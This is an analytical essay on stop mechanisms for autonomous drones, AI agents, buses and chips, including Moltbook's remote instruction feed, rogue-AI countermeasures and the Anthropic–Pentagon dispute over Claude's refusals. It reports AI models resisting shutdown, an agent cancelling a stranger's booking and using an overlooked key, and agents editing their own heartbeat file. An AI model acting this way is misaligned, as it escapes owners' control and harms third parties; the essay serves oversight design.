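The directive seems to be in tension with itself here. It defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. But an operator cannot step in if an enemy jams the only link to a distant weapon. Taken literally, the definition would then require the weapon to stop firing by itself. A weapon that did so whenever it was jammed would be a poor defence against an enemy who jammed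 it and fired a salvo of rockets.

The core of the military case is that if a force stops whenever it loses its links, an enemy can defeat it without shooting anything down. Such a force can also fail with no enemy involved, as the Navy's boats did off California. Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous attack while the United States deliberates. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and a drone that fails inert under jamming would give an adversary that ability. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Under heavy jamming, a designer may have to choose between these two requirements.

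This case is strong against a drone that drops out of the sky five seconds after losing its link, but weaker against one that can finish an attack a person has ordered, or one that can act alone for 20 minutes within a fixed area and then locks its weapon. Neither of these last two designs needs a constant link, and a jammer cannot extend the time limit. The main dispute is over how much a drone may do between losing its link and reaching that limit, especially whether it may choose someone or something new to attack.

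CSIS describes software that directs many drones at once by combining intelligence, assigning tasks and keeping the drones out of one another's way, and expects it to take over decisions about targets as well. Drones under such software could have perfect links and receive regular heartbeat signals while no person was making any decisions. A dead-man timer on the drone would not detect this, because the controlling software would still be running. Bondar and Mande therefore want the directive to treat software that selects targets and directs drones as a weapon system in its own right.

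The Pentagon is reorganising to use more drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon office that CSIS considered best placed to integrate autonomous systems began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

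### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. DroneXL, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone's operators sent it towards the station and left onboard software to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. A CSIS analyst called these the first documented deaths from a Russian drone that selected its own targets.

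The evidence that nobody was flying it is fairly good. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer but no radio antenna in the wreckage of this and other Molniyas that had attacked the city. The missing antenna alone would not be enough, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates on a much simpler autopilot. But the computer's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack. All this comes from one side in the war, though someone else could check the physical evidence.

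The cause of the deaths is less certain than the headline suggests. According to the Ukrainian account, the software failed to avoid a building on the way to its target, rather than mistaking the people for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, or might have hit it too. People had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The acting mayor said that Russian drones hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people, but the report does not establish how many of those drones had a pilot. The strike therefore shows that a drone without a link can kill people through a navigation error that nobody can correct, but not that such drones kill more civilians than piloted ones sent to the same places.

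The drone flew in a group of about six that neither transmitted signals nor received commands, so the city's defenders could not find them by listening for signals or stop them by jamming. For the same reason, the Russian operators could not have used a kill switch if they had changed their minds after launch.

Russia appears to be treating these attacks as tests. It began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May, and Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could correct them. Better software might have avoided the apartment building, but it would also have been more likely to reach the propane tanks.

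A navigation error can also carry a drone well beyond the battlefield. If a drone loses its satellite signal and flies 300 kilometres on a heading five degrees wrong, it ends up about 26 kilometres off course, which could take it across a border. A drone with a link could report the error or receive an order to turn back. If it has no link, only its own navigation or a time limit can stop it. If the time limit only locks the weapon, the aircraft may still come down in the wrong country.

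In a letter about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Removing the link would stop an adversary from forging commands, but it could still deceive the weapon by putting a decoy in front of the camera.

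## Can AI software agents be made to depend on a live permission?

Many AI agents need something from other people's computers at every step, unlike a drone that finds its own target, which may need nothing from its operators after launch. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as arranging a business trip. The program sends the model a description of the task and of what has happened so far, and the model replies with the next action, such as a search for flights. The program runs the search, adds the results to the description and sends it back to the model, repeating this process until the model replies that the task is finished.

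An AI software agent needs a model and a computer to run on. It also needs credentials, such as passwords, to get into other systems, and often money. Someone can withdraw each of these, but different people may control them, and some may take longer to withdraw than others.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | When it takes effect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on a company's servers | The company | At the agent's next request, often within seconds | A second model |
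| A downloaded model | Whoever controls the computer | When that person deletes it or cuts the power | Another copy |
| Computing power | The cloud company or the computer's owner | Within seconds or minutes | Another computer |
| Credentials | The agent's owner or the service that accepts them | At once, or when they expire | Other credentials |
| Money | The owner, the bank or the card company | At the next payment | Credit or another account |

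### A stop that already exists

An agent that uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, already has something like a dead-man mechanism. Each reply works like a heartbeat, because without it the agent has no next action. If the provider closes the account, the agent finishes its current step and then stops, with no need for a timer. The stop doesn't latch, though, because many programs retry failed requests, so the agent may resume as soon as the model is available again.

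OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built by Peter Steinberger, can run with or without a live permission. According to a developer's note on Glama, it can use a hosted model from Anthropic or OpenAI, or a model on the user's own machine. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes people buying a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, just to run OpenClaw, so that it couldn't destroy their main computer. One user's agent bought a car after negotiating with several dealers by email.

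Anthropic or OpenAI can halt an agent in someone's home by refusing its requests if it runs on a hosted model. This doesn't work with a local model, because the user has downloaded the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and the developer can't recall them. The user can still shut the agent down, but nobody else can do so remotely. A model small enough for a home computer is usually less capable than the best hosted ones, which gives many users a reason to keep depending on a hosted model.

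A provider also has to know which agent to stop. If a company runs 1,000 agents through one account with one key, the provider may not be able to tell which agent sent a request. If it can't, it has to stop all 1,000 or none. Giving each agent a separate key solves this problem, as long as the agents can't use one another's keys.

The same dependence makes the provider a source of common-cause failure. If a hosted model works 99.9 percent of the time, all 1,000 agents stop together for a total of nearly nine hours a year. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a deliberate shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. The obvious plan is to switch the agents to a second provider. If the two providers are equally reliable and fail independently, both are down at once for about half a minute a year.

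But an agent that switches providers automatically will also switch when the first provider cuts it off on purpose. Either provider can keep it running, just as either the pedal or the twist handle could keep the train moving at Waterfall. The owner can avoid this by sending every request through a gateway, a server that checks whether the agent still has permission before passing the request to either provider. The agents can then keep running through a provider's outage, and the owner still has a single place to stop them. But they will all stop if the gateway fails, and the gateway can't stop an agent that can reach a model by another route.

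### Credentials that expire

A permanent password works until somebody changes it, so a forgotten agent could keep using one for years. A short-lived credential expires on its own, much like the lease on a workstation's copy of a file. The owner's server gives the agent a token, a signed message that states what the agent may do and until when. To pay a bill, the agent presents the token to the company's payment system, which checks the signature and expiry time. The agent needs a new token before the old one expires, and the owner can stop the agent by refusing to issue one.

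This is safer than a robot's timer in one respect. A robot enforces its own permission, so it can keep driving if its computer freezes. The payment system enforces the agent's permission, and will reject an expired token whatever state the agent is in. That is useful because AI models have sometimes resisted being shut down, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

Choosing how long a token lasts is like choosing a timeout. Suppose tokens last an hour, agents renew them only when they run out, and the payment system does not check whether the owner has since withdrawn permission. When the owner decides to stop an agent, its token has half an hour left on average, so an agent that takes one action a second can take another 1,800. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 150. But a ten-minute failure of the server that issues the tokens stops about a sixth of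 the agents with hour-long tokens and all of those with five-minute ones.

Agents could instead renew an hour-long token after 30 minutes. An outage of less than half an hour would then stop none of them, but an agent would keep its permission for an average of 45 minutes after its owner refused to renew it. Alternatively, the payment system could check each payment with the issuing server. The owner could then withdraw permission at once, but any failure of that server would stop every payment.

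A time limit alone is a weak safeguard for software that acts quickly. A delivery robot moving at 10 miles an hour can't go far in five seconds, but an agent that can pay out $100 a second could spend $30,000 before a five-minute token expired. A $500 spending limit would stop it after five seconds, however long the token lasted. This matters for assistants like OpenClaw, which can spend money on a user's behalf, as *Agents Unleashed* points out.

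Expiry also doesn't disable credentials that the owner has overlooked. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message, found a key for OpenAI's services and used it to have the message transcribed. The result was helpful, but letting the agent's own token expire would not have stopped it from using that key.

Expiry also doesn't help if a service doesn't check permissions properly. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), Willison quotes an agent that was trying to get its user into a gym class. The agent found that the booking site let anybody cancel anybody else's reservation. It tested this by canceling the reservation of the person at the front of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. A more limited token would not have prevented this, because the site didn't check whether the agent had permission to cancel that reservation.

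### What an agent leaves half done

An agent can stop at a bad moment, just as a robot can stop on a crosswalk. Suppose an agent has to change a traveller's flight. If it cancels the old ticket and its token then expires, the traveller has no flight. If it books the new ticket first, the traveller may end up with two, which costs money but is easier to fix. Designers can often order the steps so that an interruption at any point does limited harm. Databases offer a stronger safeguard called a transaction, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do, but it usually can't cover bookings with both an airline and a hotel because they seldom share a database.

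An owner could also copy the category 1 stop, in which a machine comes to a controlled halt before it loses power. When permission ends, the agent would get one more minute and a token that lets it finish or undo its current step but not start another. This suits a planned shutdown but is riskier if a thief controls the agent, because even a token that only undoes bookings could cancel many of them in a minute.

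An agent could refuse a job that would outlast its permission, just as a drone can't take off without enough time left to land. This works for a routine task such as copying a set of files, but less well for an open-ended one such as finding a car at the right price, because nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

Stopping the agent doesn't stop everything it has started. It may have scheduled emails, ordered goods or rented a server that keeps running and costing money. To find all this, the owner needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. The owner could also require every server the agent rents to shut down on a fixed date unless a person extends the rental.

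The record is also useful before a restart. If the agent sent a payment but stopped before the confirmation arrived, it may send the payment again when it resumes. Many payment systems can recognise a repeated request, but only if the agent gives it the same label as the first. This is a reason to have a person check the record for unfinished work before restarting the agent, rather than letting it resume as soon as its permission returns.

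### Instructions from Moltbook

In January 2026 Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, gave thousands of OpenClaw agents a common source of instructions. Its front page listed 32,912 agents when Willison described it. A user signs up an agent by sending it a link. The agent then downloads instruction files and adds a regular task, which is to fetch a file from Moltbook whenever at least four hours have passed since its last visit and follow the instructions in it.

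A delivery robot stops when it loses its heartbeat signal, but an agent using OpenClaw's heartbeat system just misses an update if Moltbook goes offline, and carries on with its other work. Whoever controls the site can give agents new instructions by changing the file they read there, but can't stop them by taking the site offline.

Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI systems, warned that users had better hope the owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". A rug pull is a sudden betrayal by the people behind a project. Willison did not report that either had happened.

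The four-hour interval would slow both an attack and the recovery from it. If all the listed agents visited every four hours at random times, a changed file would reach about 137 of them a minute, or half of them in two hours. If the owner then restored the original file, the correction would take another four hours to reach them all. Some of the listed agents may have been inactive, and many others might not have obeyed the false instructions. Willison thinks the latest models are better at refusing malicious instructions, though still a long way from being guaranteed safe.

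As with the Mozi botnet, a digital signature on the file would keep out most intruders but not the owner or anyone else who held the signing key.

The same file could contain an order to stop if Moltbook stopped responding, but the order would be only a line of text that the agent might misread or ignore. *Agents Unleashed* also notes that an OpenClaw agent can edit its own heartbeat file. A dependable stop has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the payment system or the owner's gateway.

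### Stop functions in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which could be read as ruling out an agent that strands a traveller between two bookings. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so regulators will have to decide what it means in each case.

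This is a kill switch, and nothing in the article requires the system to stop if the person overseeing it is no longer there.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU has moved the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets a date of 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. It also moves machinery to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the machinery rules, so Article 14 may never apply directly to a delivery robot.

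Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In November 2027, a company could therefore start selling a job-applicant screening agent that has no stop function. The exemption might not last long, because developers change their agents often. The assistant that bought a car would probably never be covered, since shopping isn't one of the high-risk uses.

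California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and would have had to describe in detail when it would do so. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

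A full shutdown covered the training of the model and every copy "controlled by a developer", so the developer would not have had to be able to stop a copy that somebody else had downloaded. The bill partly filled this gap by also requiring the operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill covered. This duty could have applied to a downloaded model on a big rented cluster, but not to one on a Mac Mini.

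Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but not because of the shutdown clause. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His point about size has some merit here, because small models are the easiest to run without a provider. But it supports adding other safeguards more than it supports leaving the largest models without a shutdown capability.

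SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 instead, has no shutdown requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics had called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Those objections would be strong against a duty to stop every copy of a model, but they are weaker against SB 1047 as passed, which did not cover downloaded copies. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the missing shutdown requirement among SB 53's gaps.

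The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would revive the idea nationally. It was introduced on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechTarget reports that its $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit the bill to major developers. TechTarget advises other companies to consider, in their contracts with AI suppliers, how a supplier might intervene.

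Unlike an immediate shutdown, throttling might give agents time to finish what they were doing. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear what a kill switch would shut off. It could close one customer's account and stop only that customer's agents, or shut down a popular model and stop the agents of everyone who uses it.

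### When there is nothing left to withdraw

In the extreme case, an AI has copied itself onto computers around the world and no longer depends on any one provider, owner or account. No such AI is known to exist. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures the United States could take against one at short notice and without help from other countries. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

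One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. It is very uncertain how much equipment this would disable, since many buildings provide some shielding. The pulse could also cripple power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer expects this to be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes, and it would at best contain the AI without removing it. It would also disrupt banking, public safety and much else, and cut the link to every fleet that relies on the internet. Robots designed to fail inert would stop in the street and compliant agents would lose their permission as their tokens expired, possibly before the shutdown affected the AI it was aimed at.

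The third is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. These would do less damage to everything else, and Vermeer considers them more promising. But they are speculative, and they could themselves escape control.

Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks these measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. He therefore recommends that governments and companies agree on a plan before any crisis, so that people in many places could act quickly on the machines within their reach. Since even the plan might fail, he particularly stresses preventing an AI from reaching this position at all.

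## Who holds the switch, and what can they do with it?

In 2022 thieves took farm machines from Melitopol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, but somebody disabled them remotely. Nobody could make the thieves return the machines, but a harvester that won't start is worth little more than its parts. Cases like this are the best argument for letting a maker or dealer keep a switch.

The same switch would also disable a harvester that a farmer had bought honestly. The holder might use it by mistake or on a government's orders, and a week without a harvester in August can cost a farmer much of the year's income. Authentication, the main defence against outside attackers, wouldn't prevent this, because the command would be genuine.

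### Starlink in Ukraine

A network operator can stop machines without sending them a command. SpaceX's Starlink satellites link many boats and drones to their operators, and a machine that depends on this link is of little use where SpaceX provides no coverage. An accidental outage had this effect on US Navy boats off California.

SpaceX may also have cut off service on purpose. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* relays a claim that Elon Musk sabotaged at least one Ukrainian attack by unexpectedly shutting Starlink down. In the best-known version, Ukraine had sent sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage had never been on there, and that he had refused an emergency request to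 activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea.

In either version, drones that needed Starlink could not reach the fleet. The difference matters more for planning the next attack, because a navy can find a fixed boundary by sending out an unarmed boat but cannot test whether someone will cut the link halfway through a mission. Musk has said that Starlink was not designed for drone warfare, and a company may reasonably not want to take part in an attack. But even by his own account, one businessman decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack.

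By early 2026 Russian troops were also using Starlink, reportedly with thousands of terminals, and SpaceX could not simply switch off the whole area because Ukrainian forces relied on the network too (The Washington Times, 2026). According to DroneXL (2026), SpaceX's first step was a speed limit that disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour. This would cut off fast drones on either side, but not a terminal in a trench.

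The second step was a whitelist of terminals allowed to connect. On 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals that nobody had registered in Ukraine. Users could register through DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia, the government's app for public services (Kolomychenko 2026, Carnegie Endowment).

A whitelist can cause false stops and missed stops. It cuts off a Ukrainian unit that hasn't registered its terminal, but if Russian soldiers capture a registered terminal, it keeps working until somebody reports it. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* gives an estimate of about 30,000 Starlink systems in Ukrainian use and reports that units had bought many of them themselves, with no official record. If 2 percent of the systems had missed registration, 600 would have been cut off. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the vast majority of users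 had registered in time and the change caused no serious problems, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

It is harder to judge how much the cut-off hurt Russia. DroneXL described a collapse of Russian command in several sectors, while a source in Ukraine's General Staff claimed only that there were fewer attacks in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)). Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who had a reason to present the measure as a success. The effect may also have been brief. OSW reports that Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that on 9 February Beskrestnov said Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own satellite terminals to the front. Cutting off a service this way probably does the most damage the first time, before its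 users have arranged a replacement.

Ukraine would find it much harder to replace Starlink. Fedir Venislavskyi, who chairs a parliamentary subcommittee on defence innovation, told a news agency that the country wants a space force with at least eight to ten satellites, heise online reports. But he said replacing Starlink would take several hundred to begin with, and that there is no budget for them.

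### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, ran a test to find out what the makers of its electric buses could do to them. It put a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL in an isolated site inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. But Yutong had digital access to its bus's control systems for software updates and diagnostics, and in theory someone could exploit this "to affect the bus".

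ScandAsia adds that this access covered the battery and power management systems, which could give Yutong a way to stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so a technician had to plug in a cable. Newsday went further, reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter worded its finding more cautiously, and seems to have found a way to shut the buses down without showing that anyone had used it.

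Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. The promise about approval offers less protection if only Yutong's own procedures enforce it, because the company could change them or a government could order it to. The claim about what updates can affect would be much more reassuring if true, but it is hard to reconcile with access to the power systems. An independent tester could try to settle this by sending a bus an update that cuts its power.

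Britain, Denmark and Portugal also opened inquiries, although OECD's *European Governments Investigate Remote Control Risks in Chinese AI-Enabled Electric Buses* (2025) records no actual harm. Screening makers by nationality would miss part of the problem, because any maker that can update a bus remotely may be able to stop it.

Removing remote access slows urgent repairs. If a technician needs half an hour to update each bus by cable, correcting a dangerous brake fault in 300 buses takes 150 hours of work. As a compromise, the operator could receive every update first, test it on one bus, and then release it to the others. The maker could then no longer stop the fleet on its own, but urgent repairs would have to wait for the test.

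### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers have proposed building an expiring permission into the chips that train and run AI models. A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a signed message that identifies the chip and states how much it may be used. With a 720-hour licence, for example, a protected circuit on the chip would check the signature and count down the hours of use. At zero, the chip would stop or slow drastically until its owner loaded a new licence. Because the circuit counts working hours instead of checking the date, the chip needs neither a clock nor an internet connection. But an owner could save up the hours, since a chip left unused in a warehouse for a year would still have all 720 left.

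The security case for requiring chips to have a renewable licence is that export controls mostly act once, when a company sells the chip. If smugglers then take it to a country that the United States has barred from buying it, it can run there for years. If the chip needed a licence to run, it would run for at most another 720 hours after the issuer refused to renew. A government could also refuse licences to a data centre running a dangerous AI system, without sending anybody inside.

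But the issuer could stop legitimate owners in the same way. If every advanced chip needed a new licence each month, whoever signed the licences could shut down most of a country's AI computing within weeks by not issuing new ones. A thief who copied the signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and it would be difficult to replace the public key built into millions of chips.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected to such controls in 2025 under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a control built for a government also gives attackers a target. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can turn off. The security objection is weaker against a published licensing scheme, which has no stop command to forge, although an attacker could still stop the chips by blocking their license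 renewals.

The US Chip Security Act, which people often discuss in the same terms, is meant to reveal whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and does not require a licence or any other shut-off. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would have the Secretary of Commerce require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic visits by auditors to count the chips would qualify, and so would having the chip respond to a signal that helps establish its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the visits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

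The 2025 text explicitly did not require a shut-off. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the bill also told the Department of Commerce to assess whether further mechanisms were needed, including ones that slow a chip down or disable it. The Center also argues that even location tracking could create new vulnerabilities. The two readings are compatible, since Congress can decline to require a kill switch now and still ask whether to require one later. A chip that already responds to location checks would also be easier to modify so that it stops working when it fails one.

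The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

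The bill is not yet law, and Congress could still change its text. In July, lawmakers expected to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill along with two other chip measures (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

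### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that makes an AI model can influence the model's behavior without a switch, by training it to refuse certain tasks. In September 2026, a US appeals court accepted that this influence can be a national security risk.

The dispute was over a contract. Anthropic let the Department of War use its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

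The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law does not require a bad motive. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

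Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing and able to enforce terms the department dislikes. CCIA shares her concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), though the trade association had supported Anthropic in court.

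A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had reached the opposite result a month earlier on a parallel designation under a different law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the department's systems, and could not see what the department asked it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. The one refusal Lin discusses was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

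The two courts applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They also considered different kinds of control. A provider that hosts a model can stop it by refusing requests, but Anthropic had handed over copies that would keep running whatever Anthropic did. It could now influence only the next version. The department could avoid that influence by keeping the old version, but it would fall behind as better models came out. It could also test each new version before using it, as Lin found it already did, though no test covers every order a soldier might give.

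The majority is right that a commander whose software refuses an order gains nothing from knowing that the refusal was principled. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, Anthropic's open refusal to allow two uses sets it apart from its competitors, and its training alone does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, considers that difference enough. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Yet a supplier that agreed to every term could still change its mind or accidentally train in a fault, so replacing Anthropic removes a declared limit but leaves the department dependent on whoever trains the model.

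On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to.

### Dividing the power

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who made the case against Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's prohibitions. This is a crude way to divide power between two parties, and it would fail if, for example, a missile were eight minutes away and the call took ten.

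The United States divides power over its nuclear weapons in two main ways. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. Many weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, and nobody can arm them without a code that their guards do not hold. If the code never arrives, the weapon stays inert, so the lock protects against theft and a rogue crew. Both measures slow a launch slightly, and an enemy who cut off the people with the codes could prevent it altogether. Neither measure restrains the president, who can order a launch alone, since the officers verify that the order is genuine without judging whether it is wise.

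Cryptographers can divide a key among more people. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. To let any three of five people recover the key, the method uses a parabola and gives each person one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two people together learn nothing about the key. Practical versions use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. Related methods let three people sign a command jointly without ever putting the whole key in one place.

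Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder has a 90 percent chance of answering within five minutes and a 1 percent chance of being willing to misuse the switch.

| Who must agree to a stop | Chance that enough answer in time | Chance that enough would misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | about 1 in 20 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
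| Any three of five | 99.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring three of five people is safer and more dependable than relying on one, because the stop still works if two people don't answer. It is slower than letting any one of the five act, because the stop has to wait for the third reply. The figures also depend on the five people being independent. If they all work for one company, a single court order or a single threat from its owner could influence all of them, so at least three should belong to other organisations.

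These arrangements work differently when a fleet needs permission to keep running, as with a chip licence. If two people must both sign each renewal, either can shut down the fleet by refusing, so the two-person rule doubles the number of people who can do so alone. If any three of five people can renew, stopping the fleet takes three refusals. A signer who is asleep has the same effect as one who refuses. That is tolerable for a licence that lasts a month, but people can't sign a heartbeat that has to go out every second, so machines would have to send heartbeats automatically under a longer permission that people had signed.

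A public log exposes misuse but does not prevent it. Each entry records a command and includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If the holder later alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and anyone with a copy can detect the change. A log of Starlink's coverage in 2022 could have shown whether SpaceX turned the service off near Crimea or had never turned it on. But publishing it at the time would have shown Russia where Ukrainian drones could not go, so an independent auditor might have to keep such a log confidential until the danger had passed.

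Logging adds almost no delay if the machine executes each command before it is logged. If the machine instead rejects any command that is not yet in the log, the switch holder can't act in secret, but a crashed log server blocks every emergency stop.

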